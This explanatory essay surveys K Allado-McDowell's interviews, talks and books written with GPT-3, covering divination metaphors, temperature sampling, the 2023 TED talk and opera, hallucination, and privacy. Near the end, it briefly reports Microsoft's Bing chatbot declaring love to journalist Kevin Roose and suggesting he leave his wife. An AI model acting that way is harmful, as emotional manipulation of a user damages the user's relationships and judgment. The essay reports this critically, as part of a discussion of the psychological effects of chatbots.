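# K Allado-McDowell's interviews, talks and public conversations on AI

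## Interviews about writing with GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

K Allado-McDowell is a Californian writer, musician and artist who uses the pronoun "they". They founded Artists + Machine Intelligence at Google, in 2015 according to Long Now's speaker biography *K Allado-McDowell*. The program brought artists together with the company's AI researchers, gave them money and technical help, and held conferences, according to a 2018 biography from AND Leuven. Their best-known book, *Pharmako-AI* (2020), is a written exchange with GPT-3.

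GPT-3 was a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it to a limited group of users in mid-2020. A user typed a prompt and the model continued it. The essayist Gwern, who tested it at length that year, explained that people steered it by writing prompts rather than by programming it in the ordinary way.

That summer Allado-McDowell had taken four months off work to finish a science fiction novel. They got access to GPT-3, typed in a diary entry, and two weeks later had a different book. Allado-McDowell explained their rules in a 2023 conversation with the writer Erik Davis, which the psychedelics magazine DoubleBlind published. They wrote a passage, used it as a prompt and picked the best reply, after which neither text could change. Gaian Systems' *The Infra-Human* reports that at the American launch they also described how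 they "pruned" replies they disliked and nudged the model in another direction. The discarded replies are not in the book. Readers can tell the two voices apart because Allado-McDowell's words are in a bold serif type and the model's are in a lighter sans serif.

The title of *Pharmako-AI* comes from *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both poison and cure. Allado-McDowell took it from the poet Dale Pendell, whose three *Pharmako* books are about psychoactive plants. In *Technology, Psychedelics and Healing with K Allado-McDowell*, a November 2023 episode of the podcast The Good Robot, they added a third meaning, scapegoat, which strictly belongs to the related word *pharmakos*. In their view, AI resembles a drug because it alters the thinking of anyone who uses it, and it becomes a scapegoat when people blame it for their own decisions. Partly for that reason, Allado-McDowell put only their own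 name on the cover, since they had chosen the words and wanted to answer for them. The other reason was that two names would not fit elegantly.

### The oracle and the mirror

The earliest interview ran in Slate in 2020, and the Indian news site The Wire republished it as *What it's Like to Write a Book With an AI*. The interviewer and Allado-McDowell wrote in a shared Google document, so the answers are more carefully worded than those on later podcasts.

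Asked whether GPT-3 had been a tool, Allado-McDowell said that by the end it worked more like the Tarot or the I Ching, the Chinese divination book. It showed Allado-McDowell things already latent in their own thinking. The deeper they went, they said, "the more dangerous it felt", because the replies were changing how they understood themselves and what they believed.

A moment in the same interview shows how that might happen. Allado-McDowell said GPT-3 had been "adamant" that it was one expression of a linguistic process that also runs through people, plants, animals and minerals, then added, "Or was that my idea?" The typefaces show who produced each sentence, but readers can't use them to tell where an idea came from, because every GPT-3 reply continued a prompt that Allado-McDowell had written.

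They also said the exchange had gone dry at one point, like a brainstorm on too much coffee. When they told the model that they missed the heartfelt gratitude of contemplative practice, they found that its output became profound, as though GPT-3 had been waiting for them to speak from the heart. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to have been waiting for anything, is that a model that continues text also continues its register, so a warm, devotional prompt makes warm, devotional sentences more likely. The sentences can still have value for the person reading them.

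Allado-McDowell said they were not an academic philosopher, "nor is GPT-3", and could not claim philosophical validity for the book's ideas, although its tone might suggest a stronger claim. They recommended reading it as science fiction that draws on Californian spiritual "traditions" (the interview's quotation marks), and as a manifesto for a way of engaging with AI that expressed their values.

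Allado-McDowell ended the interview by comparing AI to a mirror. They said that how people use AI will reveal more about people than about AI, because it reflects their priorities and amplifies their actions, "for better or worse". Their example of a poor use was AI that drives up engagement on social media. They said a slower and more creative approach might lead to insights into language and reveal the systems' unaddressed limits and biases.

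Allado-McDowell returned to the image of the mirror on *Interdependence*, the podcast of the musician Holly Herndon and the artist Mat Dryhurst. The episode was released on 2 February 2021 and lasts almost 96 minutes, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Interdependence*. The notes to Interdependence's *Pharmako-AI* list its subjects as creating with an inhuman partner, the nature and history of intelligence, and turning art and technology towards healing. The most concrete evidence from this period is in a passage quoted in HOLO's *K Allado-McDowell on the Surprises of Co-Writing a Book with AI*. For some years Allado-McDowell had privately used the hand axe as a symbol of technology shaping human thought, and GPT-3 then produced a hand axe in its text. They said it almost felt as if the AI had reflected things they were "subconsciously putting in the text".

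The hand axe is a stock example in writing about how tools shaped the human mind, and GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of such writing. Prompts about language, evolution and technology would make that image more likely for anyone, whether or not it was a private symbol for them. It is still a good story, and it is easy to see why it impressed Allado-McDowell.

### *Amor Cringe* and a more ordinary tool

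By 2022 Allado-McDowell had a second book, *Amor Cringe*, to discuss, and spoke in more practical terms. It is a short novel about an influencer who lives in the basement of a TikTok house (a shared home where people make videos for the app) and looks for God. The book grew out of conversations with Emily Segal, a co-founder of its publisher, Deluge Books, about the meaning of "cringe", the embarrassment of watching someone else embarrass themselves.

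Allado-McDowell dropped the rules of their first book when writing *Amor Cringe*. They copied, pasted, rewrote and moved generated passages without using typefaces to mark the source, and lost track of which text was their own and which was generated. Their one new rule was to take the most cringe-inducing option whenever they had a choice. In *K Allado-McDowell & Emily Segal*, a 2022 conversation in the art magazine Outland, Allado-McDowell compared this rule to the objective function of a machine learning system, the quantity that training is meant to maximize.

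Their reasons for loosening the method were practical. In Deluge Books' *K Allado-McDowell discusses AMOR CRINGE with Peli Grietzer*, the transcript of a launch talk with a literary theorist, they said GPT-3 was "pretty bad at writing fiction". The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and could not use anything earlier. If a gun appears in the first act, they said, it goes off in the first act. In the Slate interview, they had said their prompts for the earlier book were 100 to 3,000 words long, and the longest of those would have exceeded this limit. Either the figure was imprecise or the model never received part of what they had written.

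The critic Dawn Chan had reviewed *Pharmako-AI* with some wonder in Bookforum's *OK, Computer*, calling the writing obscure, trite, inventive and beautiful by turns. By the time she interviewed Allado-McDowell in spring 2022, for *K Allado-McDowell in conversation with Dawn Chan*, the author's own wonder had faded. They called AI "a handy tool" and said they had begun to use it like a word processor. They said readers had been generous to the first book because it was new. Allado-McDowell now wanted prose at least as good as a person's unaided work, and had grown more critical of the model's output. Generated text could read like a drone, with the same character throughout, so they had to add change and conflict themselves.

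Allado-McDowell mostly praised the tool for modest benefits. They said generated text is easy to throw away because the writer hasn't revealed themselves in it. The writer can treat it as a sculptor treats a found object and ask whether anyone would want to read it, whereas their own draft makes them ask, "What does this say about me?" Allado-McDowell had also learned to leave gaps in a chapter outline for the model to fill, much as a rapper leaves room to improvise. The model's output still surprised them. It included the narrator's speech about sitting in church, pretending to pray and feeling "deceived by all of it", and they credited the model's replies with much of the religious theme that developed throughout the book.

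Chan remarked that the novel's characters, who recognize every cultural reference but have lived through little of it, sounded like AI. Allado-McDowell agreed that such a system has every reference but only written descriptions of how any of it feels. Speaking with Grietzer, Allado-McDowell went further and argued that a model can judge what is likely or appropriate after a prompt but can't cringe, because cringe is a judgment the body makes before the mind has words for it.

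Grietzer had expected a shaman communing with the totality of language, and was surprised to find someone who talked about GPT-3 the way musicians talk about a synthesizer. "Maybe that's just artists being artists," Allado-McDowell replied. In the same talk, though, they disagreed with researchers who hold that a person is only a bundle of models, and proposed a heavy dose of psychedelics as a cure. By 2022 Allado-McDowell was less enthusiastic about GPT-3, but still held to their view of consciousness and remained interested in divination, which came up again in the interview with Chan.

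### Tarot and temperature

Chan had asked what "temperature" meant, a setting that Allado-McDowell taught to architecture students in a class on writing with GPT-2, the older and free model. They explained that the model lists possible responses and ranks them by probability, and that a higher temperature makes it choose from a wider range. More exactly, the model ranks possible next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. Each candidate *i* gets a score *s*, and temperature *T* turns the scores into odds:

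p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose three candidates for the next word have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the chances become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and the text becomes more predictable. At 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Temperature changes how often the model picks the less likely words, but not the order of the candidates. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt gives much the same text each time.

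Allado-McDowell told Chan that with the temperature set above zero, the process is like a Tarot reading. You shuffle with a question in mind, draw a card and interpret its symbol as an answer, though another shuffle would have brought another card. "It's the randomness function that's oracular", they said, and not really the AI. They said ritual gives people a frame for drawing meaning out of chance. They likewise told Segal in Outland that the meaning comes from the structure a person wraps around the statistical system.

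A text can matter to a reader without any author having meant it, just as a card can help someone think about a divorce. Davis had made a similar argument in his newsletter Burning Shore in 2021, that people can get meaning from the I Ching whether or not they believe in a spirit behind it. The idea also fits an experiment in which Segal took poems made with AI to a poetry workshop and sometimes told the group how she had written them. When she did, people were horrified, because they badly wanted the poems to have come from her own mind and feelings. One workshop is weak evidence, but the readers were clearly supplying part of the meaning themselves.

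The comparison with Tarot is limited because every card in a shuffled deck is equally likely, whatever the question and whoever asks it, while a language model computes its odds from the prompt. In the interviews, Allado-McDowell moves between two explanations of why GPT-3 felt revealing. The first is chance, in which a random symbol jolts the reader into a new thought. The second is reflection, which they described to Grietzer as pattern-matching that gives "the effect of seeing your subconscious on the page". Words picked at random from a dictionary would also provide the jolt, whereas reflection would work even at a temperature of zero, without randomness. The hand axe, if it shows anything, supports the second explanation rather than the first.

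Someone who consults the Tarot normally takes the card that comes up, but Allado-McDowell could ask GPT-3 for another reply and keep the best one. They told The Wire that the best output resonated with their own ideas and expanded on them. If one reply in ten resonates by chance, a writer who looks at ten has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that does. The book shows readers the replies that were kept. Its recurring images also have an ordinary explanation, which Allado-McDowell gave in a note at the front that Gaian Systems quotes. GPT-3 kept no memory between sessions, and the images recurred because they entered the author's thoughts and dreams and the author fed them back in.

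The model may still have insight, but a reader's experience of insight, however strong, is poor evidence of that, because selection and interpretation would produce much the same experience if the model had none. To find out, one would have to look at the discarded replies, or give the same reader output from a stranger's exchange with the model and see whether it resonated just as well.

In the conversation with Segal, Allado-McDowell also claimed that text generated at a high temperature takes on some of the quality of the moment in which it was made, much as astrologers think of the time of an event. They mentioned that the two weeks of *Pharmako-AI* had fallen in an important astrological period for them. The prompt certainly carries the writer's mood and circumstances into the text, but the random draw does not, because it depends on numbers from a generator that has no connection with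 the writer's life. According to DoubleBlind, when Davis raised the subject of belief in 2023, Allado-McDowell told the audience that whether a Tarot reading is "ontologically real" is "kind of beside the point", because it changes how people understand their lives either way. That is hard to fault as a rule for making art, but less comfortable as a rule for a tool that a great many people consult. Davis, an admirer of the book, had earlier warned in Burning Shore that mystification was an "enormous problem" when society already put blind faith in algorithms.

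### Marraccini's objections

Allado-McDowell's third book with GPT-3, *Air Age Blueprint* (2023), is a fictionalized autobiography that moves between California and the Peruvian rainforest. After it appeared, the critic A.V. Marraccini reviewed all three books for Outland in *Silicon Valley Bible*. The review was the harshest this work received, and it called most of the prose "tiresomely pseudo-philosophical". Marraccini has a long interest in literature made by rule and chance, and so was not hostile to the method.

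Marraccini objects that the people whose writing GPT-3 was trained on, which OpenAI scraped without asking them, are "strikingly absent" from the books. The Wire put the training text at 499 billion tokens. *Pharmako-AI* does address bias in that text. Bookforum describes Allado-McDowell noticing partway through that both they and GPT-3 have cited only men, and turning the exchange towards Octavia Butler and Donna Haraway. But in the interviews of these years, Allado-McDowell says little about the use of the text without consent or pay. They had told Grietzer that they knew the debate on AI ethics well and did not find it as interesting to unpack artistically. Artists may choose their subjects, but Marraccini argues that this choice is easier for someone who founded a program at Google and had access to GPT-3 before the public did.

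Another objection concerns the use of Indigenous practices. Marraccini argues that the books dissolve particular traditions, above all the ceremonial use of the psychedelic brew ayahuasca, into a general New Age culture, and that *Air Age Blueprint* puts words into the mouths of Indigenous "puppet characters". The earlier interviews offer evidence for and against this. In 2020 Allado-McDowell called their sources Californian and distanced themselves from the word "traditions", which is more candid than claiming ancient authority. In the same answer they named accounts of nature-based practice, including a book on Indigenous science in the upper Amazon, as a better guide to non-human intelligence than most science fiction. Burning Shore reports that they also spent part of each year in the Amazon, fasting and communing with "incorporeal entities".

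Marraccini overstates one point, claiming that the books expect a superhuman AI, together with shamanic practice, to "save us all". The claim has some basis, since the review quotes a passage from *Pharmako-AI* that calls for "a new Singularity", and Allado-McDowell wrote those words, not the model. But Allado-McDowell had named the book after a poison as much as a cure, and had told Slate's interviewer that AI would amplify whatever priorities people brought to it.

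Allado-McDowell did not discuss the review in the Good Robot interview that November, though they did call themselves a product of the Bay Area, clichés included, and described how a psychedelic revelation there can end up as a pitch to investors. They discussed Indigenous practice most fully in the February conversation with Davis, though not in reply to Marraccini. The narrator of *Air Age Blueprint*, apprenticed to a shaman, wonders "do I belong here?", and Allado-McDowell said they had written the book partly to work out what using psychedelics means in their own culture. They answered with the idea of "contamination". Nobody shaped by modern life can take up a pure practice, they argued in DoubleBlind, so nobody gets to be "the pure one", and something worthwhile may still grow from the mixture. This concedes the charge of inauthenticity, but Marraccini's complaint is also about who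 speaks for whom, and who gains by it. A writer can accept that every tradition is mixed and still be responsible for the lines they give a Peruvian shaman.

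## The TED talk of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, Allado-McDowell gave a short talk at the TED conference in Vancouver on how people might keep what is best in themselves while living with AI. They spoke as an artist who still worked on Google's program for artists. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, had made language models famous, so Allado-McDowell no longer had to explain to audiences what a language model was. TED put the recording online in September.

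The session was about art and AI, except for an appearance by Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok, who had just testified to Congress and was there to defend the app against calls for a ban (TED, 2023). Chew was an unusual fellow speaker for Allado-McDowell, who had set a novel in a TikTok house. The other speakers were the curator Eileen Isagon Skyers, the video maker Bilawal Sidhu and the data artist Refik Anadol, who had made the cover image for *Pharmako-AI*.

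Allado-McDowell called ethics and power open questions, and asked whether people were "at risk of losing what makes us most human". They answered with the principles of creation, collaboration and care, and illustrated each with an example from their own career.

Allado-McDowell's example of creation was a novel written with GPT-3. According to Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023), they said its characters and story arcs could only have come from the collaboration, and added: "Together we created something more compelling and imaginative than either would have alone." The first claim is almost certainly true, but it would also be true of a novel plotted with Tarot cards or shaped by a forceful editor, because any change of method produces a different book. It is harder to know whether the novel is better than the one Allado-McDowell would have written alone, because that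 version doesn't exist. Improving on GPT-3's unaided work was not difficult, given what Allado-McDowell had said about its fiction a year earlier.

Allado-McDowell argued for collaboration on the grounds that the voices that go into machine learning help shape what comes out, so a well-rounded AI needs many kinds of people to take part. The technical premise is sound. Their example was bringing artists into Google's research, where artists can usefully change which questions the researchers ask. But a language model's voices come mainly from its training text, and a few invited artists make little difference to that. By the talk's own reasoning, the largest group of collaborators is the people whose writing went into the models, and Marraccini complained that nobody had asked them. Collaboration is also the only one of the three principles that bears directly on power, and a company that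 invites artists in still decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

From the idea of care, Allado-McDowell moved to the boldest claim in the talk, that the highest purpose of AI is to be healing. TED's notes explain that this means using AI, above all, to discover new ways of helping people heal, through both art and science. This is a claim about what people ought to build, so an experiment couldn't prove it, and someone who ranked knowledge or justice higher would need an argument to change their mind. But it assumes that AI can help people heal, which can be tested. The emphasis on healing was also a change from *Pharmako-AI*, whose title refers equally to poison and cure.

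### *Song of the Ambassadors*

The example of care was an opera, *Song of the Ambassadors*. Allado-McDowell used the talk to introduce it and then, according to TEDxTallinn, gave the stage over to a performance. They had conceived the piece and written its libretto with GPT-3. The libretto is a hymn to the sun, space and life, and three singers play the ambassadors to them. The composer, Derrick Skye, combined traditional Ewe music from Ghana with Persian classical music, electronics and environmental sounds, according to Digital Storytelling Lab's *Song of the Ambassadors*. Skye's own page for the Vancouver performance, also titled *Song of the Ambassadors*, describes the work as an opera first, but also as "a meditation and a neuroscience experiment".

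Six months earlier, on 25 October 2022, Lincoln Center had presented the opera as a work in progress at Alice Tully Hall in New York. Derrick Skye promised a union of technology, science and "sound healing" in a notice for the evening. Shanta Thake, Lincoln Center's artistic director, sat beside the performers and wore an EEG monitor, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Anadol's software turned the signal into bright, imaginary flowers that kept changing size, color and shape.

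Thake's flowers were part of the show, not the research. The monitor was simple and inexpensive, and Thake told the New York Times reporter Frank Rose, "I'm using my brain as a prop." A living brain always gives off some signal, so the flowers would have kept moving even if Thake had been bored.

Two neuroscientists conducted the research, Ying Choon Wu of the University of California, San Diego, and Alexander Khalil, who teaches music at University College Cork. University College Cork's *New York Times reports on the work of CACSSS Researcher* (2022) explains the method and reprints part of Rose's article. Wu and Khalil collected data on the behavior of many audience members and used it to make a kind of "heatmap" of the moments when people were most engaged. They then used the heatmap to decide where to look in the brainwave recordings and interviews, which came from a much smaller group.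 Skye's page also lists heart rate among the measurements. The team's descriptions don't give the size of either group, but at the rehearsal Rose attended, Wu and Khalil had been monitoring the brainwaves of two volunteers.

This is a sensible way to study attention, because an EEG headset produces a lot of noisy data and it helps to know which minutes matter. But an experience can be engaging without healing anyone. To show healing, the researchers would have needed to measure how people were before and after, and to compare them with people who had spent the evening doing something else. None of the descriptions of the project mentions such a comparison.

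There don't seem to be any published results either. When Rose's article appeared, days after the preview, Wu and Khalil had not yet analyzed their data. In July 2024 Wu told the Swartz Center for Computational Neuroscience's *The EEGLAB News #18* that the team was "still analyzing a lot of the multi-modal data" from Lincoln Center and from a museum study in San Diego. *Publications*, a list from Wu's institute, the Institute for Neural Computation, covers 2019 to 2024. It includes the opera among the journal articles, but that entry is for the production itself, and the list has no paper on what the headsets recorded.

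In a panel discussion at Lincoln Center before the preview, Khalil said that minds extend through the body and into the world, that music lets them lock onto a rhythm and, through it, onto one another, and that the places where this happens could be thought of as "healing places". The audience cheered.

*Audience synchronies in live concerts illustrate the embodiment of music experience*, a study of 123 concertgoers who wore sensors, supports part of this. The researchers compared pairs of listeners and found that their heart rates, breathing rates and skin responses moved together more than a chance baseline would predict, though not in every piece of music. They lost more than half of the heart-rate data to technical problems, which shows how hard such work is outside a laboratory. Evidence of synchrony can't establish whether it benefits the listeners.

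*Music mindfulness acutely modulates autonomic activity and improves psychological state* (2025), a Yale-led study unconnected with the opera, is a closer test of the healing claim. The researchers enrolled 38 adults with moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, 22 in person and 16 online. A mental health worker led the meditations while a musician improvised. The in-person participants wore heart and EEG sensors. After a baseline recording, they did one part of the session with music and another without, in varying order. On questionnaires, participants reported less stress in the short term, both in person and online, but only the in-person sessions made people feel more connected to others. This is modest evidence that live music combined with meditation can help people who are struggling. *Song of the Ambassadors* is also a meditation with live music, so some of its audience may well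 have gone home calmer.

AI is probably not the reason. The Yale sessions did not use it. In the opera, GPT-3 helped write the words and Anadol's system made the pictures, while the search for effects on the body relied on headsets, heart monitors and interviews. So far, the opera is not evidence that AI heals anyone. To find out what AI added, someone would have to stage the piece again with a libretto by a poet and an ordinary film of flowers, and see whether the audience felt any different.

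Allado-McDowell has described the project more cautiously than they did in the talk. In a remark that the Digital Storytelling Lab quotes, they wondered whether a composer could "compose with states of consciousness" if researchers could find any correlation between brainwaves and a listener's experience, and added, "That would be awesome." This makes the opera a way to look for such a correlation, which doesn't require anyone to have found one already. It also means that the talk's claim about AI's highest purpose can be read only as a hope.

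### Garbage, genius and making a living

After the talks, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, brought Allado-McDowell back on stage with Skyers, Sidhu and Anadol. The session had been cheerful. Sidhu had said that young creators no longer needed expensive tools or esoteric knowledge, only a vision and a knack for working with AI models. Allado-McDowell was blunter, saying that a flood of images was inevitable now that anyone could type a prompt and get one. Axios quotes them as saying, "It's mostly going to be garbage that comes out of it."

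They thought great work was still possible. They said AI was a new medium and "it requires a new genius to show us what is really exciting". According to TED's notes, they added that the field was wide open and that anyone might define it.

The arithmetic partly supports Allado-McDowell. If only one generated image in 100,000 were any good, a billion images would still include 10,000 good ones, though the volume would make them harder to find. The appeal to genius also fits poorly with the rest of the talk, which had praised ideas that no single creator could have had. Perhaps the new genius would be a person and a model working together, but then it is not obvious who the genius is. Allado-McDowell had given their own answer on the cover of *Pharmako-AI*, where theirs is the only name.

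Axios had a different objection, that the session had hardly discussed how AI would affect artists' incomes. It noted that photography upended the business of commercial art, even though it did not kill painting, and that many writers and illustrators feared employers would find AI work "good enough" to replace them. According to TED's notes, the subject did come up briefly, when Anderson asked the panel about a market full of people who can make art in seconds and about whether copyright needed new rules.

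Allado-McDowell's prediction about art, that most generated images are bad and a few will be wonderful, may well be right. But the objection is about images that are "good enough" for uses such as a brochure, and illustrators depend on that work for their income. The line between garbage and good work was also less clear than it sounded. Earlier that week, a German photographer had turned down a prestigious award and revealed that the winning picture was generated by AI.

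Allado-McDowell came closer to the subject six months later, in *Seeing Outside of Ourselves*, an interview with Lorna McDowell (2023) for the magazine Berlin Art Link. McDowell mentioned that some artists were worried about "losing" their work to AI-generated media, and asked what people should consider when they make art with AI. Allado-McDowell answered only the part about making art.

Allado-McDowell had often compared writing with AI to musical improvisation, but this time they used the comparison as a warning. A musician who plays with someone else picks up a lick or a style and carries it into later work, and people who use AI pick things up from it in the same way. They said artists should therefore watch how these tools affect their creativity and their voice. On the common complaint that AI images all look alike, they agreed that it is easy to think you have found something unique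 and then discover that other people have found it too. They also called image generators "very hard to control" and thought artists would need a new language for working with them, a different view from Sidhu's emphasis on vision and a knack.

Allado-McDowell's remedy was for artists to find their own voice within the tools, as Andy Warhol had done. Warhol used pop iconography, screen-printing and the methods of mass media, and still made pictures that were recognizably his own. "I trust that artists will do that," Allado-McDowell said, though they expected it to take time.

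This is good advice for an artist, and it makes some economic sense. A client who wants a particular person's work will not accept a substitute, so a distinctive voice offers some protection. It protects least where the client never cared who made the work, as with much paid illustration, and other people can ask a model to imitate a recognizable style. Allado-McDowell said that finding a voice was what it took "to be satisfied as an artist", but that doesn't guarantee an income. The choice of Warhol is revealing because he spent the 1950s, before the soup cans, as a commercial illustrator in New York, drawing shoes for advertisements, and Axios was worried about jobs like that.

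## Conversations in Berlin in 2023 on AI risk, art and other species

The interview appeared on 31 October 2023, when Allado-McDowell was the first writer in residence at Gropius Bau, a Berlin exhibition hall. They were writing essays for its journal without using AI, because they wanted to slow down and explain the subject to the average museum visitor. They also recorded a 45-minute episode of Gropius Bau's *Beyond and Within*, a podcast on AI and art, with the host Eliane Eid and the journal's editor at large, Robert Maharajh. The episode came out on 11 December.

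In March 2023, Interdependence released a live recording of an earlier conversation about machine sentience and communication between species. Allado-McDowell and Mat Dryhurst had recorded it on 8 July 2022 at HKW, a Berlin arts center. HKW's *Interdependence Live* (2022) described the evening as a discussion of *Air Age Blueprint* and of how humans and non-humans could come together to save the planet. ChatGPT did not exist yet, but machine sentience was in the news because four weeks earlier Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had said publicly that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. By the autumn of 2023 chatbots were everyday products, and people also wanted to know whether they could believe the chatbots' answers and what happened to the things they typed.

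### Everything is hallucination

Eid began Gropius Bau's *AI All Around Us* by asking whether AI, which is always predicting, could also help people understand the past. Allado-McDowell replied that its predictions already come from the past, since a model continues a text with whatever its training text makes likely, but was wary of using AI to learn about real events because of hallucination. Most people use that word only for false statements a model makes up, but Allado-McDowell uses it for everything a model generates, including true statements, and said this was the older meaning in computer science.

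The history is roughly right. Around 2000, computer vision researchers wrote of "hallucinating" faces when their software filled in plausible detail in a low-resolution picture, and they didn't mean it as a criticism. The broad definition also fits how language models work. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, picking likely words, and both can sound equally confident. Allado-McDowell's example was medical advice, which might come from the training data or might be a new combination of words that is wrong. The patient has to look it up or ask an expert.

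But if "hallucinate" covers every output, a patient can't use the word to decide which outputs to distrust. Two models can both "hallucinate" all their answers while one is right 99 times in 100 and the other 60 times. That difference matters a great deal to a patient, and people have to test the models to find it.

Allado-McDowell added that human perception is hallucinated too, in the sense that the brain reconstructs the world from sensory input. But someone who mistakes a coat for a burglar can look again, and their senses will usually correct the mistake. A chatbot answering from its training alone gets no such correction while it writes. Connecting it to a search engine helps, though it can still misread what it finds.

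Allado-McDowell sees art as a place where "it's okay to be wrong". A novelist, unlike a reporter, may invent a historical climate disaster and build a story on it. While writing *Air Age Blueprint*, Allado-McDowell wanted a name for a form of government that would represent the interests of other species. They typed "we might call this" and GPT-3 continued with "symbiontocracy". There was no fact for the model to get wrong, so the invention had no downside. The same freedom is harder to defend for the book's Peruvian shaman, given Marraccini's complaint about puppet characters.

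Allado-McDowell said that "at least with the previous AI models", art might be a better use than any other. The qualification was wise, because models have since become useful for much besides art. Making things up is also valuable wherever someone can easily check the result. A programmer can run made-up code to see whether it works, but an error in made-up medical advice may only be discovered after it has harmed the patient.

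### Half a sentence at a time

Eid had written a monologue for a short film and asked ChatGPT to turn it into a script. Allado-McDowell wanted to know how that had gone, because they found ChatGPT "much more constrained" than the tools they were used to. They said that people who ask a model to finish a story without stepping in tend to get the story most like existing ones. They preferred to alternate sentences with the model, so that either could change the story's direction. OpenAI's older Playground interface made this easy because a writer could type half a sentence and have the model complete it. ChatGPT's interface encouraged people to give an order and wait for the finished product.

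Arithmetic supports the preference. A writer who chooses between two continuations at each of 20 sentences can reach about a million different stories, while one who asks for two complete stories gets only those two. Most of the million will be no good, but the writer can steer away from those early.

The interface was only part of the difference. Later in the podcast, Allado-McDowell mentioned the filters and the reinforcement learning from human feedback that had been added to the basic network. In that training, people rate a model's replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The training can narrow the model's style, and typing half a sentence into a chat window doesn't undo that. To separate the two causes, someone would have to try the same chat model both ways.

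Eid's own experience went against the complaint. ChatGPT had split the monologue between two characters, which Eid hadn't considered and found fascinating. Scripts often have two speakers, so the model may have made a very likely choice that still surprised Eid. A predictable model can be useful to a writer with different habits. Allado-McDowell agreed that an unexpected response was part of the fun, and said the tools helped them most when they had no strict idea of where they were going.

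Allado-McDowell had also become more conventional about plot. The shock of GPT-3 had worn off, and *Air Age Blueprint* needed a quest to hold a reader's attention. They still had to keep track of the story themselves, because GPT-3 could process only a short stretch of text at a time. Even the newer chatbots of 2023 could handle only about 10,000 words, whereas leading models can now handle hundreds of thousands.

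A model with more memory still lacks whatever was missing from its training text. Allado-McDowell said that much of this text came from the English-speaking internet, including Reddit, so anyone writing with a model was writing through a casual "poster English". They liked high temperature settings for the surprises, but warned that the data might limit even those surprises without the writer noticing. They were right, because a higher temperature can't supply the idioms of a language that was hardly in the data.

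Maharajh, who is from the Caribbean, asked whether one could add Caribbean vernaculars, and whose languages have power. Allado-McDowell said that if a language is missing, so are the people who created it and their ideas, but that "you could add those back in". They had heard poetry from a model trained on Black writers, and said it had a different feeling. For their own experiment, they trained a model on Italo Calvino's novel *Invisible Cities*. It reproduced the novel's ornate sentences and repetitions, and kept generating text about cities.

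The Calvino model shows that a little extra training can change a style, though in that case a published book was available to train on. Many vernaculars are mostly spoken, and Allado-McDowell had pointed out that training on written text leaves out whole languages. Somebody has to record and transcribe these vernaculars before a model can learn them, and the speakers may not want a company to have the result. Allado-McDowell was hopeful because ordinary people could now do this sort of training easily. A community that builds its own model can decide for itself what to consent to, which is a better answer to Marraccini than Allado-McDowell had given before.

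### How much poison

Allado-McDowell returned in the podcast to the pharmakon, the poison that can also be a cure. AI could poison "our information ecosystem" with falsehoods, or it could solve problems. They therefore thought people should ask "where, when, how and how much" to use it, and with what safeguards, rather than simply whether to use it. They said art could absorb more of the poison and people could learn from it there, whereas something hallucinatory in critical infrastructure might be dangerous.

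That April, a jury gave a prize to the German photographer's picture without realizing it was generated, which started a useful argument. A generated image in hospital records could do far more damage and might go unnoticed for years.

The comparison with a drug is flawed because people usually choose to take a drug, while generated text also reaches people who haven't chosen it. Allado-McDowell gave the example of someone who looks up a word online and finds a definition that a model made up. One writer's harmless experiment can end up in another person's search results this way. Some experts share the worry: in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, 21.6 percent put the loss of a shared sense of reality among their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if they had chosen at random from the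 24 risks.

There is also no unit for a dose of AI. Toxicologists find a safe dose of a substance by measuring the harm at different doses, and nobody can do quite that for chatbots. Allado-McDowell's contrast between art and infrastructure suggests some substitutes, such as how many people a mistake would reach, how soon they would notice it and whether they could undo it. These make the argument a usable rule. The resulting advice, that a museum can experiment freely and a power company should be careful, is sensible but not very surprising.

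### Privacy and the psychology of chatbots

McDowell's feature was part of a series on privacy, but Allado-McDowell argued that AI tools needed to know people better. Unlike a friend, most chatbots at the time didn't remember earlier conversations, and ChatGPT had "no memory". (OpenAI began to add one in February 2024.) A helpful assistant would need to understand a person's life and community, and people would share such things only if the system protected them.

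One method they recommended was federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016. Each phone trains its own copy of a model on the data it holds, and sends back the changed model instead of the data. A server then combines the copies:

w = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

Here *w_k* is the settings learned on phone *k*, *n_k* is the number of examples on it and *n* is the total. If one phone has 300 messages and another has 100, the first phone's settings get three quarters of the weight in the shared model. Allado-McDowell said that the method uses statistics to protect identities, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee that, because the changes a phone sends back can reveal something about its data. Engineers often add random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

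Their other remedy was to run AI on the user's own device, so that nothing has to go to a server. They said competition after ChatGPT had made companies take more risks, and that despite companies' assurances, nothing could ensure that personal details typed into a chatbot stayed out of its training data. That is too sweeping, since a company can keep such a promise, but users usually can't check whether it has. With a local model, they don't have to rely on the promise.

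A chatbot that knows its user well may also affect that user more. Allado-McDowell told McDowell that debates on AI safety had not thoroughly addressed "the subjective and psychological effect" of these systems. Later research supports this complaint. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as unemployment, damaged relationships and mental illness. They also observed that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, warns that people may give a system emotional importance or authority it hasn't earned.

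Allado-McDowell's examples included Lemoine and Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced declarations of love and suggested that he leave his wife. *Designing Neural Media*, the first of the Gropius Bau essays, had discussed both under the heading "ontological shock", meaning that an encounter with a machine upsets a person's basic categories. (The essay names Lemoine's chatbot as Meena, but it was LaMDA, a later Google system.) Some people respond by treating the model as a self, while others decide that human selves are only models. Allado-McDowell told McDowell that both responses were "reductive", because intelligence is spread across networks in every situation, and people "are not strictly just human".

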